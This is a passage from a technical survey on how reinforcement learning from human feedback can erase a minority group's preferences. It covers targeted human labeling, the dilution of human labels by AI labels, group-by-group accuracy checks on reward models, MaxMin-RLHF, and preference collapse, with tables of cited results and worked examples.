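The method first collects some human ratings at random. It uses them to train a small model that predicts how far the AI's rating will be from a person's own, based on that person's demographic traits. It then collects the remaining ratings in batches, favoring people with large predicted errors, and updates the predictions after each batch. To keep this from distorting the averages, a rating with twice the usual chance of selection counts half as much.

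Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ratings of how polite emails were and 1,000 of how offensive Reddit comments were, both from POPQUORN. They limited human ratings to 200 per task and repeated each test 20 times. The AI labeler was GPT-5.2, and its errors were largest for raters aged 50 and over. The next table gives the politeness results. Coverage is the share of trials in which the 95% confidence interval contained the group's average in the full data, and error is the mean distance between the estimate and that average, in percentage points.

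| Method | Coverage, age 50 and over | Error, age 50 and over | Error, average of three age groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI labels, with example ratings in the prompt (few-shot) | 0.75 | 16.31 | 7.52 |
| AI labels, without examples | 0.90 | 11.46 | 7.48 |
| Correction with a uniform random sample | 0.85 | 13.63 | 6.35 |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 0.95 | 11.23 | 7.10 |

For the older raters, Perspective-Driven Inference did much better than the few-shot AI labels, but only slightly better than the AI labels without examples, which used no human ratings. Coverage of 0.75 means 15 successes in 20 trials, and 0.95 means 19. Uniform sampling had 17, so chance could easily explain its difference from the new method. The targeting also made very little difference to who was asked, collecting an average of 12.2 ratings from people aged 50 and over, compared with 9.2 under uniform sampling.

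Uniform sampling did better for everyone else. Its error was 2.93 points for people aged 18 to 34 and 2.49 for those aged 35 to 49, compared with 5.51 and 4.58 for Perspective-Driven Inference. The pattern was similar for offensiveness. Few-shot AI labels were off by 24.54 points for the oldest group. Uniform sampling reduced this to 5.64, and targeting to 5.24. For the youngest group, targeting raised the error from 2.38 to 7.31. Nearly all the benefit on offensiveness therefore came from having a human sample rather than from targeting.

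Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help the worst-predicted groups, and say it offers no advantage when the AI's error is similar for every group. They found this in two further datasets, on irony and on hate speech about Brexit. But similar error rates don't mean the AI represents the groups equally well. In the Brexit data, one group of raters called 5% of the tweets hateful and the other 21%, yet the AI's error rates for the two groups were within about four points of each other. Both groups rated the same tweets, so no single set of AI labels could match both averages. A developer should therefore check the direction of the errors as well as their size.

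The method can also assign human labeling to the wrong groups. If a group splits evenly between two answers, any labeler will disagree with half its members, so the method may use human labels for that group even when the AI already represents it as well as possible.

Most importantly, Perspective-Driven Inference estimates group averages and does not train a reward model. A developer could use it to estimate correctly that M's members choose B on 70% of contested pairs, and still have training data in which every contested pair is labeled A. Mehrotra and colleagues leave its use in RLHF to future work.

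### How AI labels dilute human ones

The simplest way to use human labels in training is to mix them with the AI's. Suppose people label 10% of the contested pairs in the group M example, and the AI labeler chooses A on the rest. Among the human labels, 27.5% are for B, so B's share of all the labels is 0.10 × 27.5% = 2.75%. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(97.25/2.75), or about 3.57 in favor of A.

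| Share of contested labels from people | Share of labels for B | Reward gap in favor of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 27.5% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 13.75% | 1.84 |
| 10% | 2.75% | 3.57 |
| 2% | 0.55% | 5.20 |
| 0% | 0% | No limit |

A still scores higher than B in every row, but the size of the gap affects how often a gently optimized assistant answers B. With the penalty strength τ at 0.5 and even starting odds, the assistant would answer B 12.6% of the time if people had labeled everything, and about 0.08% of the time if they had labeled a tenth.

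Human shares as low as 2% do occur in practice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a set of reward models, says that human effort makes up only a couple of percent of the final training pool. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did this work, which produced most of the improvement in performance. That is good evidence that a little careful human work can raise average quality, but even 20 randomly chosen people would include only about three members of M.

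*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) warns that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does not generally remove the AI's bias and may reinforce it. Adding more AI labels makes the problem worse. If the developer keeps 2,000 human labels on contested pairs and doubles the AI labels from 18,000 to 36,000, B's share falls from 2.75% to 1.4%.

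### Ways to prevent dilution

The most direct remedy is to have people label every contested pair on a subject. Suppose the developer has 100,000 pairs, 20,000 of them contested, and can afford 10,000 human labels. If it assigns the labels at random, 2,000 fall on contested pairs and 8,000 on pairs where M and the majority mostly agree. If it can find the contested pairs, it can use all 10,000 labels on them, which raises B's share to 13.75%.

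The developer could also concentrate the labels on half of the contested subjects. B would then receive 27.5% of the labels on those subjects and none on the others. This makes sense if M has a much stronger claim on some subjects than on others. For example, M's members may care a lot about family duty and hardly at all about jokes in condolence letters. Spreading the labels evenly would weaken their influence on both.

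A cheaper option is to leave the AI's labels on contested pairs out of the training data. Even 2,000 human labels, used alone, give B its full 27.5%. But the reward model is then trained on only a tenth of the contested pairs and may score new ones badly. Reweighting is a compromise that keeps the AI labels but counts each human label several times. The next table compares these options for 2,000 human and 18,000 AI labels on contested pairs.

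| What the developer does | Share of labels for B | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixes all the labels | 2.75% | 3.57 in favor of A |
| Counts each human label nine times | 13.75% | 1.84 in favor of A |
| Leaves out the AI labels | 27.5% | 0.97 in favor of A |
| Trains a separate reward model on M's labels | 70% | 0.85 in favor of B |

Reweighting also magnifies every careless mistake in the human labels. To make B score as high as A, the developer would have to count each of M's labels about 159 times, compared with 8.5 times if people had labeled everything. Twenty labels from one member of M would then count as much as 3,170 AI labels.

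Only the last option gives B the higher score without changing the result for the majority. The developer records who gave each label and trains either a separate reward model for each group or one model that takes the group as an input. But M would supply only about 300 of the 2,000 human labels. If 15 people judged 20 pairs each, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier panel, M's 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The developer also has to decide when the assistant should use M's scores, since the assistant often won't know who is asking.

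### Correcting the training itself

Xia and colleagues apply the idea behind prediction-powered inference to training. Their method builds on direct preference optimization, which adjusts the assistant to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it fits the labels. The corrected loss is

loss on all the AI labels − (loss on AI labels in the sample − loss on human labels in the sample)

where the sample consists of pairs with both kinds of label. If the human-labeled pairs come from a different source, the method also reweights them to resemble the AI-labeled ones.

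In the group M example, the AI always chooses A on contested pairs, so the two AI terms cancel on average and only the loss on human labels remains. B's effective share returns to 27.5%, even if people label only a tenth of the pairs. The correction removes the dilution, but A still scores higher.

To test the method, the researchers took existing human preference labels, reversed 40% of them at random to imitate a poor AI labeler, and restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. They then trained small models to write summaries and had GPT-4o mini compare those with reference summaries. At a low randomness setting, the model trained on the mixed labels without the correction won 65.0% of comparisons, the model trained with it won 78.8%, and one trained entirely on true labels won 80.4%. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction for image generators matched or exceeded training on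 human labels alone.

Random errors are easier to correct than a consistent bias because they don't favor any kind of answer. In the summary test, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between the plain mixture and the true labels, and it did equally well in a test on dialogue. When Xia and colleagues repeated the dialogue test with a weak language model as the AI labeler and a stronger one in place of people, the correction closed about 60%. The researchers assume a single human preference for each pair and report no results by group. A developer could correct the AI labels separately with each group's human labels, which would give M its own 70%, but the researchers did not test this.

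### Answers that nobody offered

A model can't learn a preference from human labels if none of the candidate answers expresses it. To study how much people's preferences vary, Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, first surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One answer was balanced, two leaned towards opposite values, and the fourth was the usual answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

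Most of the prompts concerned one of two contrasts that political scientists use to compare societies. The first is between traditional values, such as religion and deference to parents, and secular-rational values. The second is between survival values, such as economic security, and self-expression values, such as personal autonomy and diversity. People in every country varied widely on both. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

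The 41% probably understates how well the models' answers suit people, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's usual answer. People chose that answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. When the researchers included these cases, preferences moved towards self-expression, though many people in each country still leaned away from it.

The researchers then tested whether a model could learn each of the four values from preference data. They used prompts from PRISM and three sets of candidate answers. One set came from a single model, another from 21 models, and the third from a single model given the request for diverse values described earlier. They call the third method negatively correlated sampling because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. A judge based on GPT-4o always marked the answer closest to the chosen value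 as the best. The table shows how often a small Llama model's answers after direct preference optimization beat its original answers on that value, where 50% means no change.

| Value to be learned | Answers from one model | Answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
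| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

In these experiments, every label favored the value the model was supposed to learn, so there was no dilution. The model still learned almost nothing about traditional values from one model's usual answers, and only a little from the answers of a different set of 21 models. Buying more labels from M may therefore be useless until the answers differ in ways that matter to M. Asking for varied answers costs very little. It worked well with every method that retrained the model, but less reliably when the researchers only put examples of preferred answers in the prompt.

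GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the trained models. That is a fair way to compare sets of candidate answers, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would prefer the result. The two contrasts also cover only some of the ways people differ. A request for "diverse values" might still leave out the answer a small religious community wants.

Zhang and colleagues then used varied answers to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. For 44% of the comparisons, people also explained their choice, which can help a developer tell a difference in values from a mistake. But all the participants had to know some English, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers could balance part of the dataset by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

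### Whether retained labels reach the assistant

No experiment described here shows that retained human labels preserve a real minority's preferences in a trained assistant. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trained a model on 20% "human" labels and 80% AI labels and measured the results for different personas, which were written profiles with synthetic preferences. The "human" labels were those synthetic preferences.

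Ding and colleagues used three larger models to find pairs that the AI labeler had probably mislabeled, and bought labels for those. They could also give priority to the personas whose labels were least accurate and to a target group of 10% of the personas. In the collection of African personas, the target group's labels scored 81.0 out of 100 for accuracy when they all came from the AI. Buying 20% of the labels at random raised this to 84.9, choosing them by likely error raised it to 90.4, and giving priority to the target group and the personas with the least accurate labels raised it to 94.4.

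The researchers then trained models on the labels and tested how well each predicted the personas' preferences on new pairs. With the priorities in place, the 20% of human labels closed 75–86% of the average gap between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on true labels. For the worst-served tenth of personas, they closed 72–105% of the gap. However, a rough calculation from the study's other figures suggests the whole average gap was only one or two points out of 100.

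Giving priority to particular personas made much less difference after training. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, changing the priorities altered each measure of the trained model's accuracy on personas seen in training by at most 0.13 points. Choosing labels by likely error rather than at random improved accuracy by at least 0.37 points in the same collections. A large improvement in a group's labels can therefore lead to only a very small improvement in the model.

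The researchers picked the target group at random, so its members, unlike M's, had no particular preference in common. The model also received a persona's profile with every prompt, which let it learn different preferences for different people. An ordinary assistant often has no such profile, and the study doesn't show whether the retained labels would affect its default answers. In a small follow-up, 13 people ranked the models' answers by how well they suited a given persona, rather than the people doing the ranking. On average, they ranked the model with 20% human labels about the same as the fully labeled one, though they ranked the fully labeled one first more often.

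## Checking the reward model's accuracy group by group

Better labels for a group may hardly change the reward model trained on them, so a developer who has fixed the labels still needs to check how well the model's scores predict each group's preferences.

### Accuracy on a group's own labels

The test needs preference labels from members of the group whose labels the developer kept out of training. The reward model gets a label right if it gives the higher score to the answer that the person preferred. The group's accuracy is

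accuracy of group g = (test labels from g that the model gets right) / (all test labels from g)

and a model that guesses will get about 50%. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure for any group on the developer's list, and the gap is the distance between the lowest figure and the highest.

In the group M example, a reward model that scores answer A higher on every contested pair has a worst-group accuracy of 30% on those pairs and a gap of 50 points. Its worst-group accuracy over all pairs can still be 78%, so accuracy on the contested pairs needs to be reported separately, as it did for the AI labels.

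A reward model's overall accuracy can hold steady while its accuracy for the worst-served group falls sharply. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on labels from two groups with different preferences, both simulated by GPT-4, and varied their ratio. The last column below weights each group's accuracy by its share of the users, as a test on randomly chosen users would.

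| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, random users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's labels less accurately than chance, yet a developer who tested it on randomly chosen users would find it no worse than at 1 to 1. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 250 labels per group, which would give a margin of error of about 6 points, so sampling error can't explain a 28-point drop. But the two groups were artificial, and real groups usually have more preferences in common.

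### Matching a group's survey answers

A reward model can also resemble a group's opinions without predicting its preference labels, or the reverse. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model received a question as its prompt and scored every possible reply. Elle converted the scores into probabilities using the Bradley–Terry formula extended to several answers, then compared the probabilities with the share of each of 60 groups that chose each reply.

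The match depended more on the reward model than on the group. On a similar test with PRISM participants, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect. But the models ranked the groups in much the same order. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, rising to 0.91 for income groups and falling to 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. The models best matched Southerners with less formal education. Instructing the models to favor a particular group's views did not remove the differences between groups. A developer therefore can't count on removing them by switching to another reward model.

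This measure depends heavily on the size of the reward gaps, which doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose 55% of a group answers yes to a question and 45% answers no. A reward model that scores "no" higher by 0.2 gives "yes" a probability of 45% and "no" 55%, for a match of 0.90. Another model scores "yes" higher by 5 points, so it gives "yes" 99.3% and its match is only 0.56. The first model gets a much better match although it ranks the less popular answer higher. People may also want an assistant to answer differently than they would in a survey, for instance by staying neutral.

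### Scoring text about a group or from it

Other studies test whether reward models give lower scores to text connected with certain groups. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the average scores that eight reward models gave to research paper abstracts from eight fields, including physics and economics. They used 2,000 abstracts from each field and treated the fields as occupational groups. The averages differed significantly between fields for every model, and the models mostly gave higher scores to the same fields.

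This is weak evidence about minorities. A field is a poor stand-in for a demographic group, and the researchers assumed that abstracts from every field were equally good. Their main measure also divides the largest difference between fields by the model's average score, even though the scores have no fixed zero. If the difference is 1 and the average is 10, the result is 10%. Subtracting 9 from every score changes none of the model's preferences but raises the result to 100%.

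Dialect is closer to the concern about minorities. Elle cites work by Mire and colleagues on African American English as evidence that reward models have dialect biases. The effect on training depends on where the dialect appears. If the user writes in dialect and this lowers the score of every answer equally, the ranking of the answers stays the same. But if the reward model gives an answer a lower score for being in dialect, the assistant learns to avoid writing that way.

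In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects for race and gender. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male, and kept only requests for which that detail should make no difference. One Skywork reward model then scored the same answer under both versions of each prompt. It scored the answer higher under the white version 69.0% of the time and under the male version 73.8% of the time.

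On average, the white or male version of a prompt added about 0.24 to an answer's score. This average shift has no effect on ordinary training, which compares answers to the same prompt. But the shift also depended on which version the answer was written for. The white version added 0.33 to answers written for it and only 0.15 to answers written for the black version. Half the difference, about 0.09, is the bonus an answer gets for being scored with the version it was written for. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. These bonuses do affect training, because they reward the assistant for tailoring its answers to race or gender when neither is relevant.

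Neither effect is a measure of how accurate the reward model is for black users or women. A developer should test for both such shifts and accuracy, since passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other.

### Results on people's own labels

The best public evidence on accuracy comes from PRISM, which records who gave each label. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on the pooled labels of 1,113 participants and tested it on 278 others. It correctly predicted 64.00% of their preferences. This figure pools all the test participants, so accuracy could be lower for a group like M.

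Raj also tested whether demographic traits explained how a person's scores differed from the model's. Of six traits, including age, region and politics, only gender had a detectable effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in people's baseline scores. Baseline scores reflect how people use the rating scale, so this result doesn't rule out demographic differences in which answers they prefer. But it is another reason to look beyond the usual demographic groups for people who are badly served.

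Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, reported accuracy for clusters of users instead. Their reward model uses a few of a user's earlier choices to write a description of what that person seems to want, then scores new answers accordingly. They grouped similar descriptions into 50 clusters and measured the accuracy in each, which ranged from 58.06% to 75.08%. The average was 65.21% when every cluster counted equally, almost the same as the 65.32% when every pair counted equally.

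A larger, conventional Bradley–Terry model did less well on this comparison. Its accuracy was 63.44% when every pair counted equally, but 60.64% when every cluster counted equally. If both figures cover the same pairs, the model predicted preferences less accurately in small clusters than in large ones. This is the clearest sign in the PRISM studies that a pooled reward model is less accurate for less common preferences. However, the clusters were based on another model's descriptions of people, and a minority described wrongly could be scattered among several clusters.

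In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Deepak and colleagues (2026) grouped PRISM participants by country. They tested two general-purpose reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3, on the participants' own labels.

| Country | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chile | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 63.4% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 61.6% |
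| Australia | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 62.7% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 68.8% |

Both models do little better than guessing on the Mexican labels. But the scores imply a Mexican test set of only 122 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points even if the pairs are independent. They probably aren't independent, because many may come from the same person. The researchers included countries with just over 20 participants and kept 15% of the people for testing, so the smallest test sets could come from three or four people. Some of the error bars for Mexico are under half a point, but they appear to cover only the differences between three training runs, and more runs would not show whether a few participants were typical of Mexico.

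### How much of the lowest score is luck

Suppose a reward model serves ten groups equally well, with a true accuracy of 65% for each, and the developer tests it on 100 pairs per group. The standard error of each result is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

If a reward model is 65% accurate for each of ten groups and is tested on 100 preference pairs per group, the lowest of the ten results will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors below the true value, or about 58%. The highest will be about 72%. Sampling error alone therefore produces a gap of nearly 15 points. With 1,000 pairs per group, the lowest result would be about 63% and the gap less than 5 points.

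The clusters in Zhang and colleagues' study show the same problem. Half of them contained 105 pairs or fewer, and the smallest had 18. At these sizes, sampling error alone should make accuracy vary across clusters with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the observed standard deviation was 4. The lowest accuracy, 58.06%, is therefore no evidence that the model failed that cluster. The results also don't show that the model served every cluster well, because a cluster of 105 pairs with a true accuracy of 55% would still reach 58% about a quarter of the time.

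The developer should publish an interval with every group's accuracy. For a result of 58% on 100 independent pairs, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 68%, which includes the true 65% in the example. With ten groups, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude the group's true accuracy, so 99.5% intervals are safer. In this example, that interval runs from 44% to 72%. Intervals must be wider still when labels are dependent. With 20 pairs per person and the correlation of 0.1 assumed for the human panel, 100 labels carry as much information as about 34 independent ones.

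Testing the lowest group again with new people also helps. If it came last by bad luck, the reward model's accuracy for that group should move back towards its accuracy for the others. If the second result is just as low, the developer has found a real problem and can estimate its size from the second test, which isn't biased by picking the worst of ten groups.

### A ceiling and a threshold

The group with the lowest accuracy isn't always the worst served, because some groups are harder to predict. On contested pairs, 70% of M's members prefer B. A reward model built solely for M would always score B higher and still get 30% of their labels wrong. The highest possible accuracy on these pairs is 70% for M and 80% for the majority, so a rule requiring 75% for every group would reject even the best possible model for M.

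One way to allow for this is to measure how far a model gets from guessing towards the ceiling:

share of the possible improvement = (accuracy − 50%) / (ceiling − 50%)

If one group has an accuracy of 65% and a ceiling of 70%, the model has achieved 75% of the possible gain over chance (50%). If another has an accuracy of 70% and a ceiling of 90%, the model has achieved only half of the possible gain, although its accuracy is higher. For M, the reward model that always prefers A scores −100%, the lowest possible score.

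Several members of the group must label the same pairs before the developer can estimate the ceiling. Two members of M agree on a contested pair 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If every pair divides the group equally, an agreement rate of a implies a ceiling of

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

which gives 70% for a = 0.58. Real pairs vary, and the formula then comes out too high. If a group is unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, its agreement rate is 75% and its true ceiling is also 75%, but the formula gives 85%.

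A more cautious method predicts each member's label from the majority of the others. Its estimate is too low when few people label each pair. With five members of M, the other four predict the fifth correctly only 61% of the time. With about 20, the estimate is much closer to 70%. Neither method works on PRISM because only one person judged each set of answers, so nobody knows whether 64% accuracy on PRISM is poor or close to the best possible.

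The developer should choose the threshold, the groups and the contested pairs to test before seeing the results. One possible rule requires the model to achieve at least half the possible improvement for every group, which for M means an accuracy of 60%. A stricter rule may suit prompts about health or family, where a wrong answer harms the user more. The lower end of each group's interval must clear the threshold, because otherwise the model could pass by luck on a small, noisy sample.

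If the true accuracy for M is 66%, the developer needs about 385 independent labels for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the accuracy exceeds 60%. With 20 labels per person and the same correlation as before, the developer needs about 1,120 labels from 56 members of M. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, the result is undecided, and the developer should collect more labels before replacing people with the AI labeler.

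### Why people have to supply the test labels

Identity prompts, which ask an AI to label pairs as a member of a group would, often fail to reproduce the group's judgments. A developer who uses them because labels from M are scarce can therefore get a misleading accuracy figure. Suppose the AI ignores the identity and chooses A on every contested pair. A reward model trained on the same AI's labels then scores 100% on the simulated labels but 30% on labels from real members. If the AI instead caricatures M and always chooses B, a reward model that always prefers B scores 100%, which is impossible on real members' labels because the members disagree among themselves.

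Measured accuracy can be misleading even when the AI imitates a group's members fairly well. If the AI's labels match those of real members 80% of the time, and the reward model's true accuracy for M is 70%, the measured accuracy will be 62% when their mistakes are unrelated. It will be 90% if the reward model also errs on every pair the AI gets wrong, and 50% if they never err on the same pairs. Shared mistakes are the most likely problem when AI labels also trained the reward model. Without human labels, the developer can't tell which case applies.

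AI labels can still reduce the number of human labels needed, with the correction that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed, but the human labels have to come from M.

### After a failure

When the reward model is inaccurate for a group, the developer can train a separate model on labels from some of the group's members and test it on labels from the others. If the separate model does well, the labels contain the group's preference, and the original model missed it because it was trained on all groups' labels together. If the separate model also does badly, there may be too few labels, or the candidate answers may not differ in ways the group cares about.

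Adjusting the reward scale for each person will not improve accuracy on pairs. Raj gave every PRISM participant a multiplier and an offset to convert the model's rewards into that person's 0–100 scores. This reduced the average size of the prediction errors by 8.58%, but accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%, since a positive multiplier doesn't change which answer in a pair scores higher.

Further training on a group's labels can raise a reward model's accuracy for that group, although the evidence is mixed. Oh and colleagues used it to raise the OpenAssistant model's accuracy on the Mexican labels from 51.6% to 60.9%, and to 67.7% when they also filtered and weighted the training pairs. The same kinds of training never raised Tülu 3's accuracy above 53.6%.

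The weighting would be risky for a group like M, because M's labels would do the least to restore its preference where the original model has most completely erased it. It gives a label less weight when the original model strongly favors the answer that the person rejected, on the theory that such a label is more likely to reflect error or an extreme view. In its basic form, the weight is e^(−gap). If the original model favors A by 0.97, as in the example with human labels, a label for B has a weight of 0.38. If AI labels have pushed the gap to 5, the weight is less than 0.01.

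Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a single reward model is itself the problem. With unlimited labels, it learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the labels. On M's contested pairs, this average gives B 27.5%, which is 42.5 points below M's own 70%. The shortfall equals the 50-point difference between M and the majority multiplied by the majority's 85% share. The researchers carry this reasoning through to the assistant in what they call an impossibility result:

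loss for group u ≥ C × ε × (1 − η) / τ²

The loss is the reward the group misses, by its own standards, because the assistant was trained on the pooled reward model instead of the group's own. Here η is the group's share of the labels, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and C depends on technical properties of the models. The minimum loss is larger for a smaller or more distinctive group. The theorem's name overstates the result, which is only that a pooled model can't serve a distinctive group as well as the group's own model would. The theorem doesn't show that the loss must be large, and no single assistant could be optimal for everyone anyway.

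Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, trains one reward model per group and then looks for the assistant that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible:

maximize, over assistants: (lowest average reward for any group) − τ × (distance from the starting model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score and adjusts the assistant to raise that score. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, the method assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retrains each model on the labels of the people assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated people from two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

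For a contested pair in the group M example, centering each group's scores on zero gives the majority scores of 0.69 for A and −0.69 for B, and gives M scores of −0.42 for A and 0.42 for B. An assistant that always answers A leaves M at −0.42. If we ignore the penalty, the best MaxMin assistant gives each answer half the time, which puts both groups at zero. But this result depends on where each group's zero is set. Adding 2 to both of M's scores doesn't change the predictions of M's reward model, but M then never counts as worst off, and the assistant always answers A again. A developer who uses MaxMin-RLHF therefore has to justify how the groups' scores compare, because the reward models' accuracy doesn't determine that.

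Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of simulated groups, using GPT-4 to compare each assistant's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. Judged by the second group's standards, the MaxMin assistants won 56% to 60% of comparisons. Assistants trained on pooled labels won 45% to 46% when the first group outnumbered the second 10 to 1. The first group did no worse under MaxMin on average. This comparison favors the method, however, because its reward models appear to have been trained on groups of equal size. When the pooled labels were also evenly divided, the second group's advantage shrank to 2 to 8 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance on 50 prompts.

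Group size matters a lot. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated another of the MaxMin experiments, in which a simulated majority liked positive film reviews and a simulated minority liked short ones. As the minority's share of the data fell, the assistant's answers suited it less. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data to come close to parity with the majority. The MaxMin objective puts the worst-off group first, but it relies on a reward model of that group's preferences, which is unreliable if the group gave few labels.

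M, with 15% of the users, would fall below that level in a representative sample. To help such groups, Mukherjee and colleagues split the reward model into two parts. The first learns from everybody's labels to convert an answer into a few traits. The second learns how much weight each group gives each trait. M's labels then have to determine only a few weights instead of a whole reward model. The researchers report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's across tests on film reviews, mathematics and dialogue.

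The method works best when a minority weighs familiar traits differently. If M cares about something that hardly affects the majority's choices, such as whether an answer takes religious duty seriously, the shared part may never learn to detect it. The weights also can't be negative, so the model can't reverse the sign of an existing trait to represent a group that dislikes what others like. It needs a separate trait for the opposite preference, and most of the evidence for that trait would have to come from M.

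The 20% figure comes from one simulated task and shouldn't serve as a general rule. In the researchers' analysis, the error in a group's reward model depends on the number of labels from that group, so 15% of a very large dataset could be enough. A developer can also recruit extra members of M, as for the human panel, and keep some members' labels out of the training data for use in the next test.

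## Testing the trained assistant's answers

Suppose a reward model has learned exactly that 60% of people prefer answer A to a contested question and 40% prefer answer B. An assistant trained on its scores may still answer A nearly every time, because A scores higher and the standard method has no term for keeping the two answers in proportion. Good labels and a good reward model therefore don't guarantee that users will see both answers in proportion, so the developer has to test the assistant's answers as well.

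### How training widens a lead

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out how far the lead grows. In terms of people's preferences, the earlier formula for the theoretical optimum, with penalty strength τ, becomes

odds of answering A = starting odds × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/τ)

If the starting model gives both answers equally often and τ is 0.1, a 60–40 split produces odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant answers A 98.3% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set τ between 0.01 and 0.1.

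| Share of people who prefer A | Answers A at τ = 1 | At τ = 0.1 | At τ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

With no penalty, even the 51–49 split becomes 100–0. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They point out that a perfect reward model doesn't prevent it, and that the assistant inherits the starting model's leanings. If the starting model favors A four to one, the assistant answers A 86% of the time on a pair where people favor A 60–40, even when τ is 1.

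On uncontested prompts, the same amplification reduces errors. If 10% of labelers pick the worse answer by mistake, an assistant trained with τ = 1 gives the worse answer 10% of the time, while one trained with τ = 0.1 almost never does. A developer who weakens the amplification to help group M therefore gets more errors on uncontested prompts.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that developers can reward variety separately from closeness to the starting model. One setting should in theory make the answers follow the population's split almost exactly, but in practice quality fell as variety rose, and an intermediate setting worked best. Xiao and colleagues' method, which also rewards variety, reduced the mismatch between a model's answers and the split implied by its reward model by only 29% in one model and 41% in another.

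Other stages of training narrow a model's answers too, not just preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. In the version that reasons step by step, training the model to imitate good answers removed 62% of the original variety, and direct preference optimization removed another 4%. In the version that answers directly, the losses were 38% and 23%. Both versions ended with little more than a third of their original variety.

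The reasoning version had learned to imitate text from just two other language models, which Karouzos and colleagues think explains its early loss of variety. On prompts from PRISM, it lost 78% of its variety, and telling it to skip the reasoning did not restore it. These figures measure variety in the text as a whole, not only in the views it expresses. The reasoning version still contradicted itself from one answer to the next on PRISM prompts, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was expressing different positions or was incoherent.

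A developer should also test the starting model, because in the formula above an answer with starting odds of zero stays at zero whatever labels are collected. If the imitation stage has already removed M's answer, collecting human labels afterwards may not bring it back.

### Whether an answer covers people's views

What to test depends on which of the three pluralist aims the developer has chosen. If the assistant should present the range of reasonable views, the developer needs to test whether its answers cover that range. The people who hold a view can best judge whether an answer includes it.

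*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well eight models' answers covered different views, using 60 questions and 1,208 American participants. For each of three questions, each participant wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 on average.

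The models covered 35% to 41% of the views on an average question. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the figure only to 69%. Weighting each view by the number of people who held it gave an average of 48%. Answers that satisfied only the largest cluster on each question would have scored 52%, higher than seven of the eight models. So the models often failed to satisfy the largest cluster too, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large clusters may simply be noisier.

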